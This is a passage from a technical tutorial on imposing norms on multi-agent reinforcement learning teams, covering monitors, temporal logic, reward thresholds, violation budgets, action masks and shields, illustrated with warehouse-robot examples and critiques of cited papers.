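That proviso fails if the robot can't see the event that triggers the norm. Suppose that one crate in 20 is hazardous and only the simulator has the list of hazardous crates. The algorithm can compute the monitor's state during training, but the robot can't do so during execution, even if it remembers everything it has observed. It can still be certain of complying if it reports after every pickup, but it will then make about 20 reports for each one the norm requires.

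Alternatively, a scanner could send the robot a message about the hazard, but if the message takes one step to arrive, only two steps remain for the report. The designer could also count the steps from when the robot learns of the hazard. This makes the norm fair to the robot, but a hazardous crate can then go unreported for as long as the robot doesn't know about it.

### Temporal logic and reward machines

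Drawing up a state machine by hand is feasible for one norm but error-prone for many. Temporal logic lets the designer write the norm as a formula that software can translate into a machine. With G for "at every step" and X for "at the next step", the reporting norm is:

G( pickup → X report ∨ XX report ∨ XXX report )

Standard temporal logic describes runs that never end, while LTLf describes finite ones. In LTLf, X report is true only if there is a next step and the robot reports in it. If an episode ends one step after a pickup, with no report, the formula is false even though the deadline has not passed, whereas the monitor is left at two steps. With a weaker form of X, which is true when there is no next step, the formula would be true. The designer has to choose between the two forms. An LTLf formula can always be translated into a monitor, but in the worst case the number of states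 grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) applies LTLf and a related logic, LDLf, to a single learning agent. In science fiction, a restraining bolt is a device that keeps a robot obedient. The agent represents the world with one set of features, and the authority that imposes the rules uses another. The two sets may have nothing obvious in common. For example, a warehouse robot might detect shelves while the safety system records hazard codes. The paper shows that, under general circumstances, the agent can still learn to conform to the rules "as much as possible", which is weaker than strict compliance.

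A reward machine is a state machine whose transitions carry rewards. The reporting monitor becomes one if the move from "1 left" to "broken" carries, say, −5 and every other move carries 0. This also lets the algorithm learn more from each step, because it can reuse the step as an example for all of the monitor's five states. For instance, if the robot reported when nothing was due, the table also shows which move the monitor would have made had one step been left.

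### Splitting a norm on the team

The methods so far check one agent's history, but a norm such as the one about aisle A concerns a combination of agents' actions. One solution is to replace it with individual norms, such as the ban on robot 2 described earlier. In the one-step example, each robot's norm permits some of its own actions, and together the norms permit every pairing of those actions. These pairings form a rectangle in the reward table, whereas the permitted combinations AB, BA and BB form an L. The largest rectangles inside the L are {AB, BB}, which bans robot 2 from A, and {BA, BB}, which bans robot 1 from A. Either way, the team loses one permitted combination. This doesn't lower the best reward available in the example, because AB and BA both earn 0 and the best permitted combination, BB, earns 6. If BA earned 8, banning robot 1 from A would keep BA available, while banning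 robot 2 would rule it out.

The other solution keeps the joint norm and divides among the agents only the penalty for breaking it. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) illustrates the need for this with three robots that push one package past an obstacle. One should push sideways while the others keep pushing towards the goal. If all three receive the same penalty when the package hits the obstacle, the corrections conflict and the robots get stuck.

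Zheng and colleagues write the norm in Signal Temporal Logic, which attaches time windows to words such as "always" and "eventually". The logic also gives each history a robustness value, which is positive if the history satisfies the norm and negative if it does not. For "the package always keeps its distance", the robustness is the smallest margin in the episode, and the cost of a violation is how far that margin falls below zero.

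The method charges this cost to the robots in four stages:

1. At each step, it measures how far the package is inside the forbidden distance. Suppose that the depths are 0, 2, 5, 3 and 6 cm.
2. It records a cost only when the depth exceeds the previous maximum. The costs are 0, 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to the peak of 6.
3. It uses the simulator's equations to calculate how strongly each robot's action at that step affected the robustness of the episode. Suppose that these sensitivities are 4, 1 and 1 at the third step.
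4. It divides the cost in proportion and multiplies by the number of robots. The charges for the third step are 6, 1.5 and 1.5, and their average is the original 3.

The joint constraint stays whole, since training still compares the undivided cost with the violation budget.

In the transport task with one obstacle, robots trained with the full method reached the goal without a violation in 35.6% of episodes. This compares with 7.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, an existing constrained method, and 8.8% for training on reward alone. To isolate the effect of the split, Zheng and colleagues also trained four versions that penalised all robots equally. The best of these reached 5.6%. These robots mostly learned to avoid the obstacle by not delivering the package. With three obstacles, the full method's success rate fell to 3.5%, against 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, a difference well within the variation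 between training runs.

The split did not help in a traffic task where six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared centre. One version with equal charges completed 78.6% as many trips as unconstrained training, while the full method completed 71.4%. Both kept the centre below its limit almost all the time. The six agents had similar jobs, which may be why equal shares were already about right.

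Dividing the blame requires either a simulator whose equations the software can differentiate or many extra simulation runs. It also measures only the size of an agent's influence, so a robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle can receive the same share of the cost as one that pushes towards it. Zheng and colleagues add that the shares sum to the total cost, but learning is not guaranteed to follow the true gradient of the shared cost. The split does not ensure compliance either, since even with one obstacle the package came too close in 18% of episodes.

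### Can every policy be made compliant?

Dong (2025), in *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments*, applies a stricter approach to reinsurance, where insurers buy insurance of their own and solvency rules limit what they may agree to. Dong's model, R-CMASP, extends the Dec-POMDP with a set F of feasible pairs of state and joint action. A joint policy complies if it stays in F with probability one. A norm that depends on history fits this form only if the state includes the norm's monitor.

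Dong's lemma assumes that each infeasible joint action has a closest feasible one. It claims that, for any joint policy π, there is a policy π′ that never leaves F and gives every feasible joint action the same probability as π does. The proof moves the probability of each infeasible action to the closest feasible one.

The two-robot example shows that this cannot be right as stated. Suppose each robot tosses a coin, so that AA, AB, BA and BB each have probability 1/4, and AA is infeasible. If the other three keep their probabilities, they add up to 3/4, so AA must keep the remaining 1/4. If the proof moves that 1/4 to AB, then AB has probability 1/2 and the first property fails. The same happens whenever π gives an infeasible action positive probability. The argument does prove the weaker claim that there is a compliant policy under which no feasible action is less likely than under π at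 any given history, and which matches π wherever π was already compliant.

Even this version needs central control. The new policy chooses AB half the time, and BA and BB a quarter of the time each. Robot 1 is in A half the time and robot 2 a quarter of the time, so if they chose independently, they would both be in A with probability 1/8. Dong defines policies as local, so the robots cannot carry out this one without a shared signal.

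Assuming a closest feasible action also excludes the hard cases, where no action is feasible, such as when one step is left to report a hazardous crate and the radio has failed. The lemma does not cover reward either. The coin-tossing robots earn 4 on average, and moving the probability of AA to AB lowers this to 1.5. Neither policy meets a reward threshold of 5, but the compliant choice BB earns 6.

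### An organisation as edits to each agent's model

In *A Decision-Theoretic Characterization of Organizational Influences* (2012), Jason Sleight and Edmund Durfee give each agent a simplified local model of the task and let it compute the best policy for that model. They treat an organisation as a set of edits to these local models. The designer can change an agent's states, starting conditions, actions, rewards, transition probabilities or planning horizon.

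Sleight and Durfee ran their test on a grid where ten agents put out ten fires. Without an organisation, each agent plans as if it were alone, so several may rush to the same fire. Sleight and Durfee gave each agent its own area, overlapping with its neighbours', and expressed this same organisation through different edits. Rewards are negative because fires subtract points, so values closer to zero are better.

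| Edit | Mean reward, agents spread out | Mean reward, agents start together | Planning time, spread out (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −107.40 | −436.7 | 1,646 |
| Rewards: a penalty for leaving the area | −91.45 | −242.0 | 1,817 |
| Transitions: others may put out nearby fires | −85.14 | −222.5 | 14,606 |
| Actions: no moves out of the wider area | −94.14 | −264.5 | 551 |
| States: distant fires left out | −94.14 | −254.4 | 1,237 |
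| All of these | −87.51 | −250.4 | 5,476 |

The same division of labour therefore had different effects depending on how the designer imposed it. Removing actions made planning about three times as fast, while a penalty improved the reward slightly more but saved no time. These agents plan from a given model, so the planning times do not carry over directly to agents that learn.

Dividing the grid too strictly can be worse than not dividing it at all. In a smaller test with two agents and two fires, agents with a strict split of the grid earned −16.15, less than the −15.97 earned by agents with no organisation. Under the strict split, one agent too often had to fight both fires alone. Agents with overlapping areas earned −14.74, close to the best possible −14.37.

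In *Multiagent Metareasoning Through Organizational Design* (2014), Sleight and Durfee define an organisational influence as an edit that either limits the policies open to an agent or changes their ranking. The guides of MOISE+MARL fit this definition, since a strict role action guide limits the policies and the two reward guides re-rank them. A monitor's state is an addition to the agent's local state. According to the 2012 paper, if the agent cannot observe a feature added in this way, the designer must also provide the communication that keeps it up to date. The same condition applies to the hazardous crates. No guide corresponds to an edit to transition probabilities, and a learning agent has to find out from experience what its partners tend to do.

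The edits can dictate everything an agent does. In *Organizational Design Principles and Techniques for Decision-Theoretic Agents*, Sleight and Durfee (2013) propose that an organisation should influence only the parts of a model through which agents affect one another. In the fire task, putting out a fire affects every agent, but moving affects only the agent that moves. They compared an organisation that followed this principle with one that also overwrote each agent's knowledge of how quickly it could cross each cell. When the designer's map of the delays was accurate, both organisations raised the reward by 1.45% over 3,000 episodes. When the map was heavily blurred, the organisation that followed the principle still raised the reward by 1.40%, while the other lowered it by 7.30%.

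## Reaching a reward threshold over repeated episodes

Norms can raise or lower a team's reward, so a designer who adds them has to decide how much reward is enough. Soulé and colleagues use solving a Dec-POMDP sub-optimally "at s expectancy" to mean finding joint policies whose expected return is at least s. Solving it optimally means maximising that return.

The word "sub-optimally" is a little misleading, because a joint policy with the highest possible return also meets every threshold that any policy can meet. One way to solve the threshold problem is therefore to find the best joint policy that the norms allow. If that policy earns less than s, no allowed policy can meet the threshold. Soulé and colleagues use this method. In training, they search for the highest expected reward within the organisational specification, and they use the threshold only to decide whether the result is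 acceptable.

### Why accept less than the maximum

More policies meet a reward threshold than maximise the return, so a threshold leaves room for norms. Suppose robot 2 always takes aisle B and robot 1 enters aisle A with probability p₁. The robots never meet in A, and their expected return is 6(1 − p₁). Only p₁ = 0 gives the maximum of 6, but every p₁ up to 1/6 meets a threshold of 5.

Suppose the designer adds a second norm, that robot 1 must inspect aisle A in at least one episode in ten. The policy that earned the maximum breaks this norm. With p₁ = 0.1, the robots follow both norms and earn 5.4, which still meets the threshold. If the threshold were 5.5, robot 1 could visit A in at most one episode in twelve, so no joint policy would meet all the requirements. The threshold stays reachable only if the norms reduce the best possible return by no more than the difference between that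 return and the threshold.

Designers can also use the threshold to decide when to stop training. They can rarely prove that a learning algorithm has found the best joint policy, but they can estimate whether the current policy's reward reaches the threshold s.

### Satisficing and aspirations

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". He argued that people and firms usually lack the information and time to find the best option, so they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. They raise the level when such options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find.

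SatisfIA, a research project that published its ideas on the Alignment Forum in 2024, applies a related approach to artificial agents. Its members doubt that anyone can write down an objective that would be safe for a very capable agent to maximise. They instead give the agent aspirations, which are constraints on outcomes, such as a range for the expected total of some quantity. At each step, the agent uses a model of the world to estimate which totals each action would leave within reach. It adjusts its aspiration if necessary, then chooses at random among actions that look safe on general criteria, such as how much they change the surroundings. It may adjust the aspiration again after good or bad luck.

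A later post from the project, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, extends the idea to several quantities at once, such as how many apples to buy and the most money to spend. A reward threshold with a violation budget has the same form, since it sets a minimum for one expected total and a maximum for another. However, the project offers little direct evidence about teams that learn. Its founders started with learning algorithms, ran into difficulties and switched to planning from a known model. In spring 2024, they described their work as exploratory and without clear conclusions.

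The main objection to a threshold is that it doesn't determine which qualifying policy the team will use. With s = 5 and no norms, the robots may both take A or both take B. If each robot starts by choosing at random, its average reward is 5 when it takes A and 3 when it takes B, so the team will probably shift towards A. A threshold alone doesn't rule out extreme behaviour either, since a team that maximises reward also meets it.

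Norms narrow the choice among policies that meet the reward threshold, but only on matters the designer thought to regulate. SatisfIA's general safety criteria are meant to cover the rest, although someone still has to choose them. Without such criteria, the policy a learning team ends up with depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the random starting policy and when the designer stops.

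### How often the team must earn enough

A designer who asks for a reward of "at least 7" could mean several things. Let Y be the return of one episode, which varies by chance, and let Y₁ to Y_K be the returns of K consecutive episodes.

| Reading | Formula | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| In expectation | E(Y) ≥ s | many episodes, in which good and bad ones balance out |
| On average over a run | (Y₁ + … + Y_K)/K ≥ s | a quota for each week |
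| In each episode, with a given probability | P(Y ≥ s) ≥ 1 − δ | each episode serves a different customer |

The condition used so far, V(π) ≥ s, is the first of these. It allows returns to vary widely between episodes. A team that earns 70 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others has an expected return of 7, but it lets down nine customers in ten.

The average return over a run varies by chance. It approaches the expected return as the run gets longer, but a team whose expected return is exactly s will often finish a run slightly below s. A designer who needs to meet the quota every week therefore has to aim for an expected return above s. How many episodes it takes to check the expected return is a separate question for testing.

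### How strictly the team must keep a norm

Norms need the same care. Let C be the number of times the team breaks a norm in one episode.

| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| In every history | C = 0 in every history that can occur |
| With probability one | P(C = 0) = 1 |
| With high probability | P(C = 0) ≥ 1 − δ |
| Within an average violation budget d | E(C) ≤ d |

The first two readings agree in the Dec-POMDPs considered here, which have finitely many histories, and differ only in models with infinitely many. Suppose a robot must report at some point and tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to report now. If the episode never ended, the robot would eventually report with probability one, even though the coin could land on tails every time. In an episode of 20 steps, the coin lands on tails every time with a probability of about one in a million, so the robot fails the requirement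 on both readings.

The difference between obeying a norm with high probability and keeping the average number of violations within a budget matters in practice. Suppose every step inside the packing zone counts as one violation, and a robot crosses the zone in one episode out of 20, spending ten steps inside each time. It breaks the norm in 5% of episodes but averages 0.5 violations per episode.

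Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint for a single agent. They use the fact that the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the average number of violations:

P(C ≥ 1) ≤ E(C)

A budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees that the robot breaks the norm in at most 5% of episodes. But it also limits a robot that spends ten steps inside on each crossing to one crossing in 200 episodes.

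Whether the average limit is stricter than the probability limit depends on the budget. If both limits use the same number, the average limit is stricter, as the inequality shows. An average budget of 0.5 is more lenient, since it would also allow a robot to step into the zone briefly in every second episode. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) can therefore describe the average limit as the more lenient of the two without contradicting the inequality. The paper also derives bounds under which constraining the probability gives a better trade-off between reward and safety. With the crossing robot, for example, a designer who wants violations in at most 5% of episodes, and enforces this through the average count, gives up nine tenths of the crossings that the 5% limit would have allowed.

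*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that, with a suitable cost, a limit on the average cost implies a probabilistic limit, although the two formulations are not equivalent. A monitor can make them equivalent for a norm that a team can break only once per episode. The monitor for the reporting deadline enters its "broken" state at most once and stays there. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 to that transition and 0 to all others, the average cost equals the probability of a violation.

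### A fixed allowance in every episode

A designer may also tolerate a few violations but never more than a fixed number in any one episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies this case for a single agent and requires P(C ≤ Δ) = 1, where C is the number of violations in an episode and Δ is the allowance. An average budget of 2 would let a robot break the norm 20 times in one episode out of ten if it complied in the other nine, but an allowance of 2 would rule out any episode with more than two violations.

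The example has two actions. Going left earns a reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left exactly Δ times, reaching the damage limit, and then goes right. An agent that reacts only to its current position can't do this, because its position is the same each time. If it goes left with any positive probability, it may do so more than Δ times. Its only safe policy is to go right at once, which earns the least reward.

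Castellano and colleagues solve the problem by adding the remaining allowance to the state. The allowance starts at Δ and falls by one with each unit of damage, like a monitor that counts down. They show that an agent can do as well by seeing its position and this number as by remembering its whole history. In a team, each agent would also have to know about the damage caused by the others, as with any monitor that tracks events an agent cannot observe.

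### The two robots under each reading

If the norm is that the robots may never both enter aisle A, they can meet a threshold of 5 by both taking aisle B, which earns them 6 in every episode and therefore on average. They cannot meet a threshold of 7 in expectation, because every joint policy that follows the norm earns at most 6.

Now suppose that the designer allows them to break the norm in a quarter of episodes. The robots can agree on a schedule in which both take A in one episode and both take B in the next three. Their average return is:

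(10 + 3 × 6)/4 = 7

This meets the threshold on average and uses the whole budget. Both robots have to keep count of the episodes, and robots that choose independently cannot reach 7 within this budget. More generally, if both robots take A in a fraction f of episodes and B in the rest, they earn 6 + 4f on average.

| Schedule | Average return | Episodes that earn at least 7 | Episodes that break the norm |
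|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 6 | none | none |
| A once in four episodes | 7 | 25% | 25% |
| A every second episode | 8 | 50% | 50% |
| Always A | 10 | all | all |

The third and fourth columns are identical because the robots can earn at least 7 in an episode only by breaking the norm. With the schedule of one A in four, three episodes out of four earn only 6, so a customer who needs 7 each time gets it in 25% of episodes, whatever the average reward. If the designer wants at least 7 in 90% of episodes, the robots have to break the norm in at least 90% of them.

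A violation budget can also be met when the violations are concentrated in particular episodes. The robots break the norm in only one episode in four, but they are certain to break it in the scheduled episode, so the low average does not protect a person working in aisle A that day.

Suppose instead that the robots see a shared random signal before each episode and both take A with probability 1/4. Their expected return is again 7, and they break the norm with the same probability every time. Over four episodes, however, the result varies:

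| Times both take A in four episodes | Probability | Average return of at least 7? | At most one violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | no | yes |
| 1 | 42% | yes | yes |
| 2 or more | 26% | yes | no |

The schedule meets both requirements in every run of four episodes, while the random signal meets them in 42% of runs. The two behaviours are equally good in expectation, so a designer who cares about this difference has to define the requirement over the whole run instead of in expectation.

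### Which return to compare with the threshold

Many training methods add bonuses and penalties to the reward to steer the agents. The designer should still test the threshold on the original reward, because the threshold refers to that reward. For example, if the robots earn 6 for the task when both take B, and training adds a bonus of 2 for that choice, the training return is 8. This is above a threshold of 7, but the robots have not met the threshold because their return from the task is still 6.

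A penalty causes the opposite error. If the designer subtracts 5 whenever both robots take A, the schedule of one A in four gives an altered return of (5 + 3 × 6)/4 = 5.75. The team earns 7 for the task and stays within its violation budget, but it appears to have failed because the penalty applies even to violations that the budget allows.

In MOISE+MARL, where the threshold applies to the altered return, the distortion can be large. Soulé and colleagues multiply the bonus for each mission's goals by 1/(1 − p + ε), where p is 0 for a permission and 1 for an obligation, and ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.01, the multiplier is about 1 for a permission and 100 for an obligation. A bonus of 5 for a delivery the robot is obliged to make would then add 500 to the altered return, while the delivery itself earns 1.

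If read literally, the formula also adds the bonus again at every later step while the mission is in force, because a history that contains the goal's pattern once continues to contain it. Even when the mission is only permitted, a robot that delivers one load after 100 of its 500 actions would collect about 2,000 points in bonuses. The role penalties have less effect because the formula multiplies them by 1 minus the role's hardness, which makes them zero at the default hardness of 1.

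The designer can still train on the altered reward, which may well help the agents learn. The software only has to keep a separate total of the original reward for each episode, for the designer to compare with s.

### Requirements during training

The requirements so far apply to a policy that has finished training. Violations during training may harm nobody if it takes place in a simulator, but if the robots learn in a real warehouse, each one counts as much as a later violation.

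Violations are likely early in learning because the agents have to try out actions. If each robot chooses its aisle by tossing a coin for the first 200 episodes, both will enter A about 50 times. Suppose that they then learn to take B but keep exploring, so that each still enters A in 5% of episodes. Both will be in A about 25 times in every 10,000 episodes. Their average return will be 5.44, while the finished policy earns 6 without exploration. A threshold of 5.5 would seem out of reach during training, although the finished policy meets it.

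Researchers describe the whole of training by adding up results over the K episodes. Let π_k be the joint policy in episode k, V* the highest expected return that the norms allow, and C(π_k) the average number of violations under π_k.

Regret = Σ ( V* − V(π_k) )

Cumulative violation = Σ max( 0, C(π_k) − d )

Regret measures the reward lost while the team is learning. For a threshold s, the corresponding measure is the shortfall Σ max(0, s − V(π_k)), which doesn't penalise a team for earning less than the maximum as long as it earns at least s.

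Low regret can result from breaking the norms. Suppose both robots take A for 200 episodes and B for the next 800, under the strict norm. V* is 6, so each of the first 200 episodes adds −4 to the regret and the rest add nothing. The total regret is −800, which is lower than that of a team that complied perfectly from the start, even though the robots broke the norm 200 times.

Some analyses leave out the max in the second formula, which lets good episodes cancel bad ones. With a budget of 1/4, the first 200 episodes each exceed the budget by 3/4, for a total of 150. The other 800 each stay 1/4 below it, for a total of −200. The plain sum is −50, so the team appears to have kept within its budget throughout. With the max, the cumulative violation is 150.

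Theoretical results often show that these sums grow more slowly than the number of episodes, K, for example in proportion to √K. The average per episode then shrinks towards zero, but the total may still grow without limit. A cumulative violation of 2√K would be 20 after 100 episodes and 200 after 10,000. Castellano and colleagues point out that the usual methods for average constraints typically guarantee compliance only in the long run and may allow an unbounded number of violations during training.

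Good averages during training do not guarantee a good finished policy. A learning algorithm might switch between "both take A" and "both take B" so that the robots take A in a quarter of episodes and earn 7 on average. If the designer then stops training and saves the latest policy, the robots will either earn 6 or break the norm every time.

Wachi and colleagues divide the algorithms in their survey by when they are meant to be safe. Algorithms that guarantee safety during training typically use constraints that apply at every step, while those that limit a total over the episode are usually meant to comply only once learning has converged. One exception is an algorithm that learns entirely from recorded data, which poses no risk during training because it never acts in the real environment. The survey also notes that constraints that must hold with probability one usually give more safety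 but less reward than constraints on averages. A designer who insists on strict compliance from the first episode may therefore have to accept a lower reward threshold.

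## Removing forbidden actions

A designer who wants strict compliance from the first episode of training can use an action mask, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Masking is a form of regimentation, because an agent cannot take an action that the software doesn't offer.

### One step with a mask

Suppose that a transporter reaches the edge of the packing zone, which its role forbids it to enter. Its policy gives "drive on" a probability of 0.6, "put down" 0.1, "turn" 0.2 and "wait" 0.1. The software then does the following:

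1. It adds the latest observation to the robot's history.
2. It finds the actions that the role permits after that history, here "turn" and "wait".
3. It removes the other two.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. "Turn" now has a probability of 2/3 and "wait" 1/3.
5. It draws one of these actions at random, and the robot carries it out.
6. It updates the monitor, if the norm needs one, and passes the result to the learning algorithm.

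If M(hᵢ) is the set of actions that the role permits after history hᵢ, the rescaled policy for those actions is:

π′ᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) / Σ πᵢ(b | hᵢ), summed over all b in M(hᵢ)

Forbidden actions have probability zero. Dividing by the total probability of the permitted actions fails if the original policy gives them all probability zero. Programmers usually avoid this by removing the forbidden actions from the neural network's raw scores before converting the scores into probabilities.

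The learning algorithm must also account for the mask. If the maximum in the Q-learning update includes forbidden actions, for example, the update may use the estimated value of an action that the agent will never try, so experience will never correct that estimate.

A designer can also let the agent choose freely and then replace a forbidden choice with a permitted one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. Replacement is easier to add to an existing algorithm, but it can slow exploration and confuse learning. If a robot chooses "drive on" and the software makes it wait, the algorithm should credit the reward to waiting.

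### The role action guide and its hardness

In MOISE+MARL, the role action guide lists the permitted actions, and a hardness value determines how often the software enforces the role. At every step, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the hardness, the agent must choose from the role's permitted actions. Otherwise, it may choose any action.

The paper that introduces the framework gives two opposite versions of this test, one in its prose and one in its formula for the team's value. The description above follows the prose. In the formula, the agent chooses from all actions when the random number is below the hardness. The random number is always below 1, so a hardness of 1 would never enforce the role. The prose must be the intended version, because Soulé and colleagues describe a hardness of 1 as a strong constraint and measured no violations with it.

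Any hardness below 1 gives weak protection over a long episode. With a hardness of 0.9 and 50 steps, the probability that the software enforces the role at every step is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

This is about 0.5% of episodes. In a typical episode, the agent is free to break the rules at about five steps. If it picks a forbidden action at 10% of those steps, it breaks a rule at 1% of all steps, and about 60% of episodes comply throughout. To enforce the role at every step in 95% of episodes, the designer would need a hardness of about 0.999.

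### Why a full mask guarantees compliance

A mask that applies at every step can guarantee compliance in every possible history. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, prove this for a mobile phone network. Both the base stations, which transmit to phones, and the phones' users are learning agents. Each base station has an energy budget E for the episode and uses e in each step when it is active. The mask switches the station off whenever its remaining energy is less than e.

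Let Eₜ be the energy left at step t. The proof is by induction:

- At the start, E₀ = E, which is positive.
- Suppose that Eₜ is at least zero. If the station is off, Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ. If it is active, Eₜ must have been at least e, so Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ − e is still at least zero.
- The remaining energy therefore never falls below zero, and the station never uses more than E.

If the station has a budget of 10 and uses 3 each time it is active, it can be active three times. It then has 1 left and stays off until the episode ends. The same argument applies to a limit on how often each user may switch between base stations. A user makes at most one switch per step, and once they have no switches left, the mask allows them to request only the last station that served them.

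The proof doesn't depend on the agents' policies or on any probabilities, so it holds in every episode, even for an untrained network. But Jeong and colleagues switch the mask off during training because they want the agents to learn from violations, so their guarantee applies only after training. A designer who needs compliance during training would have to leave the mask on.

The argument extends to other norms if the designer replaces "energy at least zero" with a safe region W, a set of pairs (x, q) of environment and monitor states in which the norm is not broken. The masks allow only joint actions after which every possible next pair is also in W. If an episode starts in W, it therefore stays in W at every step. Every history that can occur satisfies the norm, so P(**h** ∈ H_N | π) = 1 for every joint policy π that obeys the masks.

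The proof depends on four assumptions:

- **The monitor is correct.** If the designer mislabels a crate as harmless, the mask will never make the robot report it.
- **The robot can observe the trigger.** A mask cannot enforce the reporting norm if only the simulator knows which crates are hazardous.
- **The model includes everything that can happen.** Otherwise a permitted action can still lead to a violation, as when the braking robot slides on a wet floor.
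- **At least one permitted action always remains.** A base station can always switch off, but agents under other norms may have no such option.

### Dead ends

An agent can run out of permitted actions under the norm of reporting a hazardous crate within three steps. Suppose the robot can report only at a reporting point and moves at most one cell per step. A simple mask removes only actions that would break the norm immediately. With three or two steps left, it removes nothing, so the robot may drive away from the reporting point. With one step left, it removes everything except "report". If the robot is two cells away by then, it can't report, so it has no permitted action left.

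The mask has to take effect while the robot can still reach the reporting point. A robot d cells away needs d steps to get there and one more to report, so with k steps left it can comply only if d + 1 ≤ k.

A shield is a mask that looks ahead in this way. Koenighofer and colleagues describe how to compute its safe region backwards, starting from the states in which the norm is broken. In each round, the algorithm marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the environment can force it into a state that breaks the norm or is already marked. It stops when a round finds no more such states, and the remaining states form the safe region. The safe region for the reporting norm is as follows.

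| Monitor | At the point | 1 cell away | 2 cells away | 3 or more cells away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None due | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 left | safe | safe | safe | dangerous (round 3) |
| 2 left | safe | safe | dangerous (round 2) | dangerous (round 2) |
| 1 left | safe | dangerous (round 1) | dangerous (round 1) | dangerous (round 1) |

The shield permits only moves that end in a safe cell of the table. A robot with three steps left and one cell to go may wait or move closer, but it may not move away. The shield also removes "pick up hazardous crate" when the robot is three or more cells from the reporting point. With these restrictions, the robot always has a permitted action, but it can never collect hazardous crates from distant shelves, however valuable the crates are.

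The computation takes time proportional to the size of the model. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states, although real applications may need more. They recommend leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. In the warehouse, the shield needs the robot's distance from the reporting point but not the value of its load.

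Randomness makes a shield with an absolute guarantee much stricter. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on 10% of moves, leaving it where it was. The shield has to allow for a slip on every move, in which case the robot would never get closer to the reporting point. The shield therefore lets it pick up hazardous crates only at the reporting point itself.

A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the agent can afterwards keep the risk of a violation below a limit. The robot has a 1% risk of failing from one cell away, where it would have to slip twice, and a 19% risk from two cells away, where one slip is enough to fail. With a limit of 5%, the shield would permit pickups up to one cell from the reporting point. If the robot then slips once, the remaining risk rises to 10% and no action meets the limit, so the designer also needs a fallback, such as taking the least risky action.

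The limit also applies to each decision separately. A robot that picks up ten crates in an episode, each with a 1% risk of missing a deadline, misses at least one deadline in nearly 10% of episodes. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take a risky action only once and still meet its safety requirement. The shield permits the action at every step, because the agent could always behave safely from then on.

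### Central and factored shields for teams

Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) developed shields for a single learning agent. They translated safety requirements into state machines and blocked an action only if it could lead to a violation. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended the idea to teams in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021).

A central shield checks the joint action. In the two-robot example, it would block only AA, so it would remove nothing the norm allows. However, the robots must communicate before every move, and the computation needed to construct the shield grows exponentially with the number of agents.

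ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduced this burden with factored shields, each monitoring one part of the environment. If agents in that part choose an unsafe combination of actions, the shield replaces an unsafe action with a default, such as staying put. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* lets shields merge and split as the situation changes. In a warehouse, two robots could share a shield when close together and have separate ones when far apart.

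### Decentralised shields

A decentralised shield gives each agent its own mask, which works without communication. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) requires that every combination of individually permitted actions be safe, and that each agent be able to track the shield's state without seeing what the others did. For example, if water flows only intermittently through an open valve, an agent that sees no flow can't tell whether its partner has closed the valve, so a shield whose next step depends on whether the valve is closed won't work.

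Computing decentralised shields directly is hard and may be impossible in some cases. Melcer and colleagues therefore start from a central shield. For each situation, they choose one safe joint action and try to add more actions for one agent at a time. They keep an addition only if every new combination of actions is safe for the agents and leaves the shield's state unambiguous to them. In several tasks, agents with the resulting shields performed about as well as agents with a central one.

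For the two robots, the algorithm might begin with BB. It can then allow robot 1 to use aisle A, because AB is safe, but it can't also allow robot 2 to use aisle A. If it considers robot 2 first, robot 1 loses aisle A instead. Either way, one robot loses aisle A altogether, as happens when the designer replaces the team norm with individual norms.

A more cautious method permits an action only if it is safe whatever the partner does. Entering A is safe for either robot only if the other takes B, so neither robot may enter A. The choice of method can affect the team's return. If BA earned 8 instead of 0, the best returns would be as follows.

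| Shield | Permitted combinations | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| Central | AB, BA, BB | 8 |
| Separate masks, robot 1 loses A | BA, BB | 8 |
| Separate masks, robot 2 loses A | AB, BB | 6 |
| Separate masks, each safe against any partner | BB | 6 |

### Promises between agents

Agents can keep more of their options if they can rely on each other's behaviour. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, arranges the agents in an order, and each may rely on guarantees from those before it. If robot 1 guarantees to stay out of aisle A, robot 2's mask can permit robot 2 to enter it. This approach doesn't work if two agents each need a guarantee from the other.

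Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) remove that restriction in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They give every agent a promise and call the full set a contract. Before training, their software checks that the promises together imply the team's norm and that the agents can always keep all of them. To do this, it computes a safe region for the whole team and then splits each set of safe joint actions into separate masks. The proof is the same induction as before. Agents can rely on one another because the software has checked all the promises at once.

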